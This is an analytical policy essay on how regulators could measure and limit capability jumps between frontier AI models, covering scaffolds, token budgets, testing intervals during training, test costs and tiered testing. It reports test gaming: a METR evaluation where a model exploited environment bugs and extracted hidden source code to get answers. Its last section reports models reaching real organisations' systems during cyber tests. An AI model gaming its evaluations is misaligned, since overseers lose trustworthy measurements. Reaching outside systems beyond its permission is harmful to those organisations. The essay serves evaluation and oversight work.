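A scaffold can also supply ability that the model lacks. ARC Prize built as much human intelligence as it could into the "Human Intelligence Harness" on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and the harness scored 95.3% on the public games. If testers used a scaffold like that for the candidate alone, they would be measuring the work of the scaffold's designers.

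OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning after every action tests them under conditions that never occur in use. Identical settings can therefore elicit two models unequally, particularly when a developer changes how it trains its models between the baseline and the candidate.

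For dangerous domains, the ruling should rest on each model's results under its best settings, because an attacker who can choose a better scaffold will use it. The regulator can limit manipulation by trying the same list of scaffolds on both models, including the developer's own, and using each model's best result. It could also give each model the same staff hours and fine-tuning budget. Testers should choose the scaffold on one group of tasks and measure the score on another, as *Harness-Bench* does, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

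Same-settings results would still help explain a ruling. If the candidate gains 6 points in every scaffold, the model has probably improved. If it gains 1 point in most and 12 in a scaffold released last week, testers should try to adapt that scaffold to the baseline before ruling.

### One curve for each model

The amount of computing power a model uses on a task can matter as much as its scaffold. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same scaffold and up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit repeatedly, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They also used earlier results from two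 cyber tests with limits of 50 and 100 million tokens.

Larger token budgets raised scores far more on some tests than on others. Going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although the sample had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points, perhaps partly because of the broken tasks OpenAI found in it. In the cyber test of 71 short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

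Newer models often gained more from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. Testing with a small budget therefore tends to understate the candidate's capability more than the baseline's, even with the same settings for both, so the measured step is too small.

For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. They found that 69% of the published sources they reviewed didn't state a token limit. Old scores are often unusable for measuring a step because nobody can tell what budget produced them.

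Two models' curves can also cross. In this invented example, the candidate scores lower with a small budget but gains more from each tenfold increase:

| Tokens per attempt | Baseline | Candidate | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| 10 million | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| 100 million | 46% | 60% | 14 points |

The curves cross at about 4 million tokens. A regulator with a limit of 5 points would clear the candidate at 1 or 10 million tokens and block it at 100 million. In AISI's data, newer models often began to succeed at smaller budgets too, so curves that spread apart may be more common than curves that cross. In both cases, the size of the step depends on the token budget.

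The limit could apply to the largest gap across several budgets chosen in advance. Results at high budgets show what a government or a well-funded criminal group could do, and results at low budgets show what many more people could afford. Testers can also compare the budgets the two models need to reach the same score. The candidate in the example reaches 46% with about 17 million tokens, a sixth of what the baseline needs, so an attack that only rich groups could afford might become much cheaper. The regulator must also decide whether equal budgets mean equal tokens or equal money, because prices per token differ between models.

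Testers need a rule for when the highest budget is high enough. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when the score is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling:

growth at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 61% with 50 million, its score is rising by 3.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the test has not yet shown the model's full ability. Even a flat curve would not prove that the model had reached its full ability, since scores might rise again with a different scaffold.

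Results also depend on how testers divide a budget. They can use it for one long attempt, or for ten shorter ones and count a success if any of them works. At the full FrontierMath budget, ten short attempts gave slightly better results on average, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with them. A regulator that used only short attempts would have raised the older models' scores, lowered the newer models' scores and measured a smaller step between them. Testing both arrangements and using each model's better result would avoid this.

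### When the candidate cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a scoring rule can change a model's apparent ability. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

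The table shows METR's three estimates of the 50% time horizon. The last column assumes a baseline of 8 hours.

| How testers score cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Step from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0.5 doublings |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.1 doublings |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 5 doublings |

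A limit of one doubling would allow the model under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but block it under the other rules. METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may increase the shortfall in measured capability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model.

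Applying the same rule to both models doesn't solve the problem if one cheats more. Under the usual rule, a candidate that cheats often can pass more easily than an equally capable one that behaves well. Testers could instead fix the bug, state clearly what is forbidden and rerun both models until they have enough honest attempts. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so this might work. In cyber offence, the exploit may be evidence of dangerous ability, and testers should record it even if it doesn't count towards the task.

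### Gains after clearance

A model can become more capable after clearance without any further pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques for tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers and producing better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they estimated how much more training compute would have given the same improvement:

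compute-equivalent gain = compute needed without the technique / compute used with it

Most techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains applied mostly to particular kinds of task.

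Newer results suggest that such gains can still be large. OpenAI's two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In July 2026, outside developers reported scaffolds that scored between 99% and 100% on the same games, one of them for $400. These scores are self-reported, and better models may explain part of them. Strands Agents, the maker of an open-source scaffold, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, while ARC Prize verified 30.16%. Strands Agents probably used the public games, so the difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

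Suppose a baseline model scored 40 points when it was the candidate, and a new scaffold later raises its score to 52. A new candidate scores 55 with the same scaffold. The jump is 15 points from the baseline's old score, but only the 3 points above its new score come from the new model. The other 12 come from the scaffold, and anyone with access to the baseline could have gained them once the scaffold was available.

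The argument for small steps depends on which systems people have had time to learn from. If users have had the baseline with the new scaffold for six months, they are familiar with its failures at 52 points, and the fair comparison is between 52 and 55. If the scaffold arrives together with the candidate, users go from 40 to 55 at once.

Retesting the baseline with current methods is therefore necessary, but it also creates a loophole. A developer could add 12 points through scaffolds and 3 through training between each pair of clearances, and the regulator would only ever count the 3. After four rounds, capability would have risen by 60 points while the recorded steps added up to 12. A regulator could close the loophole with three rules:

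1. Testers use the best methods available on the day of the test for both the baseline and the candidate.
2. They report separately how far the baseline's score has risen since its clearance. If the rise exceeds the step limit, the regulator reviews the baseline with its new scaffold as if it were a new candidate.
3. The improved score becomes the baseline for the next model only after the same waiting time that would follow a new clearance.

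Under these rules, the regulator in the example would have reviewed the 12-point rise before considering the new model. To find such rises before the next candidate is submitted, it would need to retest cleared models at regular intervals, which adds to the cost of testing.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect below the level known to be dangerous. A step limit could include one by widening the guard band to leave room for later gains. A buffer of 2 points would not have covered the 25 points from OpenAI's two settings. Buffers matter most for open-weight models because nobody can recall downloaded weights, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw access or block a dangerous scaffold on its own service.

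## When to test during training

Testing only the finished model catches a breach of a step limit too late. Suppose a candidate is 12 points above the baseline in cyber offence and the limit is 5. The regulator can refuse to clear it, but the ability already exists in the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. A thief could copy the weights, and the developer's own staff may already be using the model. Unless the developer kept copies from earlier in training, it also can't divide the 12 points into smaller steps, with time between them to learn how each version fails.

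OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned about Astra's cyber skills before the model's release, and company policies already address the dangers of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers some models that only the company uses. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Enforcing a step limit requires an earlier warning, so testers have to measure checkpoints during training.

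### The 2×, 4× and 6× intervals

The first safety frameworks set testing intervals in effective compute.

| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2× | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
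| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | Six months of improvements made after pretraining |

OpenAI chose the shortest interval between tests. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. The framework's procedures took effect when risk rose in any one category, because abilities in different domains may improve at different rates.

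Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which kept the 2024 intervals, came closest to measuring a capability step. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would have improved them. It also qualified after a set period of fine-tuning and better elicitation, which Anthropic defined in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much these added. A model that met either condition went through full testing, and the company aimed to finish and reach a decision within about a month.

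The three-month testing interval was in place for about a year. Anthropic (2026) says that one round of tests finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation, and that the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The short interval had also led teams to test frequently instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This trade-off would be serious for a step limit, since a hurried test may under-elicit the candidate.

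### What replaced them

OpenAI dropped the compute interval from its 2025 framework and did not mention the change in its change log. It now applies the framework mainly to deployments, but it tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI's announcement of the update said it needed more automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

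Anthropic dropped its fourfold interval in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Version 3.4 instead requires a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months. In July, Anthropic allowed each report to describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication, because it wants the reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it relies on structured arguments about risk.

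The EU Code of Practice leaves each signatory company to choose its own trigger points for lighter tests. Companies can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria.

OpenAI has since moved towards checks at particular stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company is still writing a framework for this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

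These newer rules are reasonable for level thresholds, where a developer mainly needs to know whether a model is near a threshold. They are weaker for a step limit because they leave the timing of tests largely to the developer's judgment. A developer that forecasts no danger may not test until training ends, and the jumps nobody forecast matter most. A check before each reinforcement-learning run would help, but a model could still gain far more than the permitted step during a long run.

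### Deriving the interval from the limit

A regulator can work out a suitable interval from the size of the step limit. If capability in a domain rises by s points each time effective compute doubles, and testers measure the model each time compute grows by a factor of k, the expected step between two tests is:

step = s × log₂(k)

At 3 points per doubling, a twofold interval gives a step of 3 points and a fourfold interval gives 6. The step also has to leave room for measurement error, e, and for the model's growth while the tests run, g. If L is the limit, the largest safe interval is:

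k = 2^((L − e − g)/s)

With a limit of 5 points, a rise of 3 points per doubling, and allowances of 1.5 points for error and 0.5 for growth, the exponent is (5 − 1.5 − 0.5)/3 = 1, so k is 2. If the scale is percentage correct, the error allowance requires a test of about 3,000 shared items, assuming, as before, that both models score about 50% and disagree on a quarter of the items.

The table applies the same limit and allowances to the three historical intervals.

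| Interval | Expected step at 3 points per doubling | Fastest rise the interval can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0 points | 3.0 points per doubling |
| 4× | 6.0 points | 1.5 points per doubling |
| 6× | 7.8 points | 1.2 points per doubling |

In this example, only OpenAI's old interval would be short enough. Companies designed the other two for level thresholds, so this is not a flaw in them. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed its tests would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. With tests at every fourfold increase, the next test would come due with room for compute to grow by another half before the buffer ran out.

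Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. A step limit has the same difficulty, because nobody can calculate k without an estimate of s. A regulator should therefore use a fast rate from past training runs instead of the average. If the average was 3 points per doubling but one run reached 4.5, the interval falls from a factor of 2 to about 1.6.

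The allowance for growth depends on how long the tests take. Suppose a training run has used the same number of chips for 60 days when testers receive a checkpoint. At 3 points per doubling of compute, the model gains another 0.5 points after 12% more compute, so the tests must finish in about seven days. If they take a month, as Anthropic envisaged in its policy, the model gains about 1.75 points and k falls to 1.5. If the developer pauses training during the tests, the model gains nothing and k rises to about 2.2.

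The interval runs from the last cleared model, so an additional test does not restart it. If compute has grown by 1.4 times and the checkpoint is 1.5 points above the baseline, half of the 3 available points remain. The next test is due after compute grows by another 1.4 times, for a total of 2 times. If the checkpoint is instead 2.5 points above, only 0.5 points remain and capability is rising at 5 points per doubling, so the next test is due after 7% more compute. Training can continue past the end of the interval only if the regulator clears a checkpoint, which then becomes the new baseline.

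A model trained from scratch starts out far weaker than the baseline, so testers can ignore its early checkpoints and use automated tests to see when it is catching up. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar comparison for security. If a model in pretraining matched one that required stronger protection against theft, the company would pause training until that protection was in place.

Each domain can have its own schedule. If the biology score rises by only 1.5 points per doubling, full biology tests are due at every fourfold increase and full cyber tests at every doubling. Between full tests, developers can run quick automated tests on many checkpoints and watch log-perplexity for early signs of a change. Both companies have used similar two-stage systems, in which quick automated tests can lead to a longer investigation by experts.

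### Testing an unfinished model

A raw pretrained model is hard to test because it continues text instead of following instructions. If asked to break into a test network, it might write the next paragraph of a story about a hacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often before a full assessment. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for testing both base models, with carefully chosen prompts, and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse.

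A raw model's score understates its potential more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best results that developers had achieved by further training models with the same pretraining compute. The base models came close to those results on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but fell far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. Base models' scores also sometimes fell as compute increased, whereas the best results after further training rose much more consistently. Testing raw checkpoints might therefore give a fair idea of written knowledge in biology, but it would be a poor way to measure cyber offence.

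The practical solution is to copy each checkpoint and give the copy a short, standard course of post-training. Testers should give the baseline's original base model the same course, because otherwise they would be comparing an unfinished model with a finished one. Suppose the results are:

| Version | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| After the short course | 45 | 48 |
| After full post-training | 51 | Not yet known |

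The like-for-like step is 3 points. Comparing the candidate's 48 with the finished baseline's 51 would suggest that the new model was 3 points worse. Full post-training raised the baseline 6 points above its score after the short course. If it adds the same to the candidate, the finished model will score 54, which is 3 points above the baseline and within a limit of 5. A pass at this stage is only provisional, however, because if the developer has found a better method that adds 10 points, the model will score 58 and exceed the limit by 2.

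Models also often improve quickly towards the end of pretraining, as developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Testing a checkpoint from before this phase therefore understates what the same compute could produce. Testers can correct for this by running a short version of the phase on a copy of the checkpoint before they begin post-training.

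### Why compute is a poor clock for reinforcement learning

The interval formula can badly underestimate gains once reinforcement learning begins, because a little extra compute can then improve a model a lot. Suppose a reinforcement-learning stage on hacking exercises adds 5% to the total training compute and raises the model's cyber score by 8 points. That is only 0.07 doublings of compute, so at 3 points per doubling the formula predicts a gain of 0.2 points. The real gain is almost forty times as large, and a rule that requires a test at every doubling of compute would not require one during this stage.

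Effective compute avoids this in principle, since Anthropic defined it by a model's improvement on relevant tasks. An 8-point gain would count as more than two and a half doublings, however little computation it took. But someone has to test the model to discover the gain, so testers can't use effective compute to decide when to run that test. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar weakness. It covers small updates with unexpectedly large increases in capability, but nobody can identify such an update without testing it.

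During reinforcement learning it makes more sense to measure the gain per day and set the interval in days:

days between tests = (L − e − g) / gain per day

If quick automated tests show the cyber score rising by 0.5 points a day, it will rise by the 3 available points in six days. The 0.5 points allowed for growth during a full test cover one day, so if the test takes longer, the developer has to pause the run or accept a shorter interval between tests.

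The developer also knows which tasks it is training on. A regulator could require a full cyber test before and after any stage that includes hacking exercises, with daily automated tests in between. Other domains would still need some automated tests, because practice at hacking might also improve a model's planning and persistence. The training score is a poor substitute for these tests, because it can rise when the model learns to exploit the scoring, and it can stay flat even as the model improves if the developer keeps adding harder tasks.

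### Forecasting between tests

Forecasts can help testers decide when to run the next full test. Testers can fit a line to the scores of earlier checkpoints, or train several smaller models by the same method and extend their trend to the size of the new one. The second approach gives a forecast before the main run begins, but it is little help in predicting an ability on which every small model scores zero.

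Even a simple forecast from checkpoints can be too uncertain for a ruling. Suppose testers have measured three checkpoints spaced one doubling apart, with an independent standard error of 1.2 points on each score. If the true trend is a straight line, the forecast for the next doubling has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Its 95% interval is ±3.6 points, so a forecast gain of 3 points would be compatible with either a slight decline or a violation of a 5-point limit. The forecast would be even less accurate if the capability jumped suddenly.

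Zhang and colleagues tested a more ambitious method on thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026. They asked how high a model's score could plausibly be after post-training, given the compute used to pretrain it. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

upper score = y₀ + M × σ(a + β × log₁₀(compute))

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, M is how far it can rise above that, and a and β set where it rises and how steeply. The curve is fitted so that about 98% of models would score below it. The fitting method counts each point by which the curve is too low for a model about 49 times as much as each point by which it is too high. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the curve reached 54% on hard mathematics problems and 83% on following instructions.

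The curve was then fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On four of the six benchmarks, the curve's error stayed within 2 points.

These figures count the models that exceeded the curve but don't measure how far they exceeded it. If the whole 2.2-point error were in the dangerous direction, about 4% of new models would score above the curve instead of 2%, but one of them might be 1 point above it and another 20. A regulator therefore couldn't use the average error as a margin to subtract from a step limit.

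The curve also failed in mathematics, where a step limit would most depend on it. New models exceeded the curve more often than intended because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training or model design could raise the attainable scores again, and that their method would detect this only when later models exceeded the old curve. They also checked the curve only within the range of compute that earlier models covered, and a training run that uses a record amount of compute is by definition above that range. Their data came from different released models, not successive checkpoints of one run, and none of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous domain.

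Their method could still provide a useful warning. If the curve suggests that further training could take a checkpoint well past the limit, testers have a reason to test it sooner. They shouldn't use a reassuring curve to postpone a test that is already due.

Better elicitation can change a forecast as well. OpenAI's 2023 framework gives a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much more effective way of prompting. They now expect a model still in training to become critically dangerous in cybersecurity within six months, so the company stops developing it until safeguards are ready. Under a step limit, testers would also have to retest the baseline with the new prompts.

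### Finding where a jump happened

Sometimes one checkpoint will be within the limit and the next far above it. If the developer has saved copies in between, testers can locate the jump without testing all of them. Suppose the developer saved 15 copies at even intervals between checkpoint 0, which passed, and checkpoint 16, which was 9 points above the baseline. The limit is 5, and with 1.5 points for error a copy passes if its measured step is no more than 3.5. Testers start in the middle and halve the range each time:

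1. Copy 8 has a step of 2.1 points and passes, so the jump came later.
2. Copy 12 has a step of 8.4 points and fails, so the jump came between copies 8 and 12.
3. Copy 10 has a step of 2.6 points and passes.
4. Copy 11 has a step of 8.0 points and fails.

Four tests show that the jump happened between copies 10 and 11. This works well for a sudden jump because capability before and after it differs by far more than the measurement error. If capability rose smoothly, neighbouring copies would differ by a fraction of a point, and the tests could only roughly locate where the model crossed the limit. In that case, testers should choose an earlier copy that passes comfortably. They should also check a few copies on either side of any apparent jump, since an ability can appear, fade and return during training.

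Copy 10 is the last compliant copy for cyber offence, but other domains may have crossed their limits earlier. If copy 6 is the last to pass in biology, training has to resume from there. The later copies still contain the jump, so the developer must protect them as carefully as any other dangerous model, and delete them once the regulator no longer needs them as evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy included deleting weights as a last resort if the company could not secure a model adequately.

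Resuming from copy 10 with the same data and settings would probably produce the same jump again. Even if the regulator clears copy 10 as the new baseline, copy 11 is 5.4 points above it and would break the limit again. The developer could repeat that stretch of training, saving copies much more often, and look for a version that scores about halfway between copies 10 and 11. It could also train more slowly on the tasks that caused the jump, or leave some of them out.

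None of this is certain to work. If the model has learned a single trick that turns many failed attacks into successful ones, there may be no intermediate version. The developer would then have to train the model without that ability or ask the regulator for an exception.

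## What repeated testing costs

Each checkpoint that testers measure adds another round of tests in every domain. For the candidate model, the computing bill is:

cost = domains × checkpoints × items × price per item

Suppose a regulator tests 4 checkpoints during a training run in 8 domains, using 1,700 items per domain, as in the earlier example of a 5-point limit. The candidate then attempts 54,400 items. This costs $272,000 at $5 an item and about $16.3 million at $300.

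These inputs are illustrative, but both prices are plausible. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 attempts by AI agents for one leaderboard cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The higher price comes from a test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which uses 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. A full run cost roughly $20,000.

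The formula leaves out the baseline, which testers must also run on the same items. If they run it once and compare all four checkpoints with that result, the total rises by a quarter, to $340,000 or $20.4 million.

### The other costs

The table adds the costs that the formula omits. Nearly all the inputs are assumptions. The main exceptions are Epoch's $300 and the price of $2.50 per chip-hour that Hugging Face uses for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

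| Cost | Assumption | Amount | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building items | $500 for each of 13,600 items | $6.8 million | Once, and again as items need replacing |
| Human comparison scores | Skilled people attempt a tenth of the items, for 8 hours each at $100 an hour | $1.1 million | Once for each version of a test |
| Computing | Both models, at $5 or $300 an item | $0.34 million or $20.4 million | Every training run |
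| Elicitation staff | Five people per domain for a week at each checkpoint, at $6,000 a week each | $1.0 million | Every training run |
| Security | Ten people guarding and monitoring the test systems, at $6,000 a week each | $3.1 million | Every year |
| Delay | Four pauses of three days, with 100,000 chips idle | $72 million | Every training run |

Testers need human scores to calculate time horizons and to judge how much danger a given score indicates, but not to subtract one model's result from another's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered each participant $150, plus a share of a $10,000 prize pool, for four and a half hours of mathematics. With forty participants, that would come to $16,000 for a single session.

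Delay is by far the largest cost in the table, although $72 million is an upper estimate because a developer could use the idle chips for other work. Running all the items at once shortens a test, but it still takes at least as long as the longest attempt, which is three days under Epoch's rules.

### Why cheaper AI does not make testing cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. But the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The 3-to-18 estimate is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

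The falling prices would do little to reduce the cost of enforcing a step limit. Prices have fallen mostly because newer models reach old scores more cheaply, but testers need the exact baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a developer changing the price of an existing closed model. The candidate model is also usually among the most expensive to run. If the price per item tripled in a year, the slowest rate in the range Gundlach and colleagues give, the $16.3 million bill would become $49 million.

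More recent figures suggest that realistic tests are already expensive. Hugging Face puts the cost of one test, in which an agent reproduces 20 research papers, at about $9,500, or $475 a paper. Running every attempt on the agent leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Spending caps can also hide what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems within the $300 limit. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. A regulator that kept to the $300 limit would have missed those three. The further attempts brought the total bill above $220,000.

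A good reason to pay for expensive tests anyway is that they give early warning of what many people will soon be able to afford. Cottier (2025) notes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, but the abilities it reveals soon become cheap. If the price of an ability falls tenfold each year, an attack that costs $3,000 in computing today will cost $30 in two years.

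Testers can save money by using fewer items, but this works better for ranking models than for measuring the size of a jump. Hugging Face describes methods that cut the computing for question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and leave the ranking almost unchanged. For agent tests, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. One method reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. If two models' scores were each off by 2 points in opposite directions, the measured jump between them could be wrong by 4 points, which is most of a 5-point limit.

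### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most realistic tests are the hardest to fit between checkpoints because they depend on people and physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for laboratory novices. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

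Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than twice as likely.

Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, expecting completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial comparing two models would need to be much larger. If 5.2% of people succeeded with help from the baseline model and 10.4% with help from the candidate model, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 330 people in each group. At the same attendance and an assumed $20 an hour,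 paying the participants alone would cost almost $2 million.

More money would not solve the timing problem. In the earlier example of a training run that had lasted 60 days, another eight weeks of training would nearly double the compute and add almost 3 points, using up all the room the 5-point limit left between tests. Analysis also takes time, and this trial's results appeared almost six months after the last session. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and participants could switch to them, so the result doesn't describe any single model. To measure a step, testers would have to give one group the same frozen checkpoint throughout.

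The trial is still valuable because its results contradict what cheaper written tests seemed to show. Models that outscored experts on virology questions gave novices little measurable help in completing the work. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source.

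A regulator could run such trials on models it has already cleared, during the wait before the next clearance. The results would arrive too late to stop those models, but they would show how much real help a given rise in automated test scores represents. Recording partial progress would provide more information from each participant. The AI group had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a pattern that was not visible in the count of finished workflows.

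### Cheap tests first

Tiered testing uses cheap automated tests at every checkpoint and expensive ones only when a cheap test's result crosses a trigger threshold. Hugging Face describes an existing version, Flash-HELM, which runs quick tests on every model and detailed ones only on the best performers.

The expected cost depends on how often the trigger fires:

cost = domains × checkpoints × (cheap test + chance of trigger × full test)

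Suppose a full test has 1,700 items at $300 each, or $510,000 per domain, while cheap items cost $5 each. The regulator sets the trigger so that the cheap test misses only 5% of candidates whose true step is exactly 5 points. The table shows the results for a compliant candidate with a true step of 2 points in every domain at each of the 4 checkpoints, assuming, as before, that the models disagree on a quarter of the items.

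| Cheap items per domain | Measured gain that triggers a full test | Chance of a full test | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 points | 73% | $11.9 million |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 40% | $6.7 million |
| 3,000 | 3.5 points | 5% | $1.3 million |
| No cheap tier | Not applicable | 100% | $16.3 million |

A small, cheap test saves little because its trigger must be so sensitive that most compliant checkpoints set it off. Using ten times as many items in the cheap test adds $432,000 but avoids more than $10 million of full tests. If every candidate must still take the full tests at the last checkpoint before clearance, as in the earlier design, the cheapest scheme costs about $5.1 million.

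The cheap test's miss rate, m, limits the whole scheme:

chance of catching a violation = (1 − m) × chance that the full test catches it

If the cheap test misses 20% of violations and the full test catches 95% of the rest, the two together catch 76%. Even a perfect full test would raise this only to 80%, because violations missed by the cheap test never reach the full one.

Repeated testing reduces misses that result from chance. If each test independently misses a violation 20% of the time, four tests will all miss it only 0.16% of the time. But a test that misses a jump because its tasks are too easy, or its computing budget too small, will probably miss it every time. If half of the 20% are misses of this kind, four tests would still miss about 10% of violations, and running more would barely lower that rate.

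Some evidence suggests that such misses are common in cyber offence. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' gains on short cyber challenges were concentrated on the harder tasks. A cheap tier of easy tasks would probably miss these gains. Mandatory full tests before clearance could still detect the jump, but only at the end of training.

The regulator can look for systematic misses by ordering full tests at random when no trigger has fired. If 20 of these audits find no violation, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about 14% of cases where no trigger fires. Twenty audits at $510,000 each would cost $10.2 million, so it would make sense to spread them over several developers and years.

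### When the tests cause harm

Cyber tests can also do damage outside the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test sessions, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*. The review found three incidents in which models had accessed real organisations' systems. A configuration error had left a contractor's supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) counted at least three firms whose models had been involved in incidents, and reported that laboratories and security companies were reconsidering how they test.

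Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal ones, according to Reuters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Some of these environments were still awaiting manual review by staff when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August.

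Under a step limit, a halt in testing would mean either stopping the training run or letting it continue past the point where a test was due. At the chip price used above, stopping for three weeks would cost up to $126 million. One fault could also affect several developers at once. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the contractor, Irregular, traced its customers' incidents to the same problem in one test scenario. A regulator could keep a second, independently built environment ready, but would have to pay for both.

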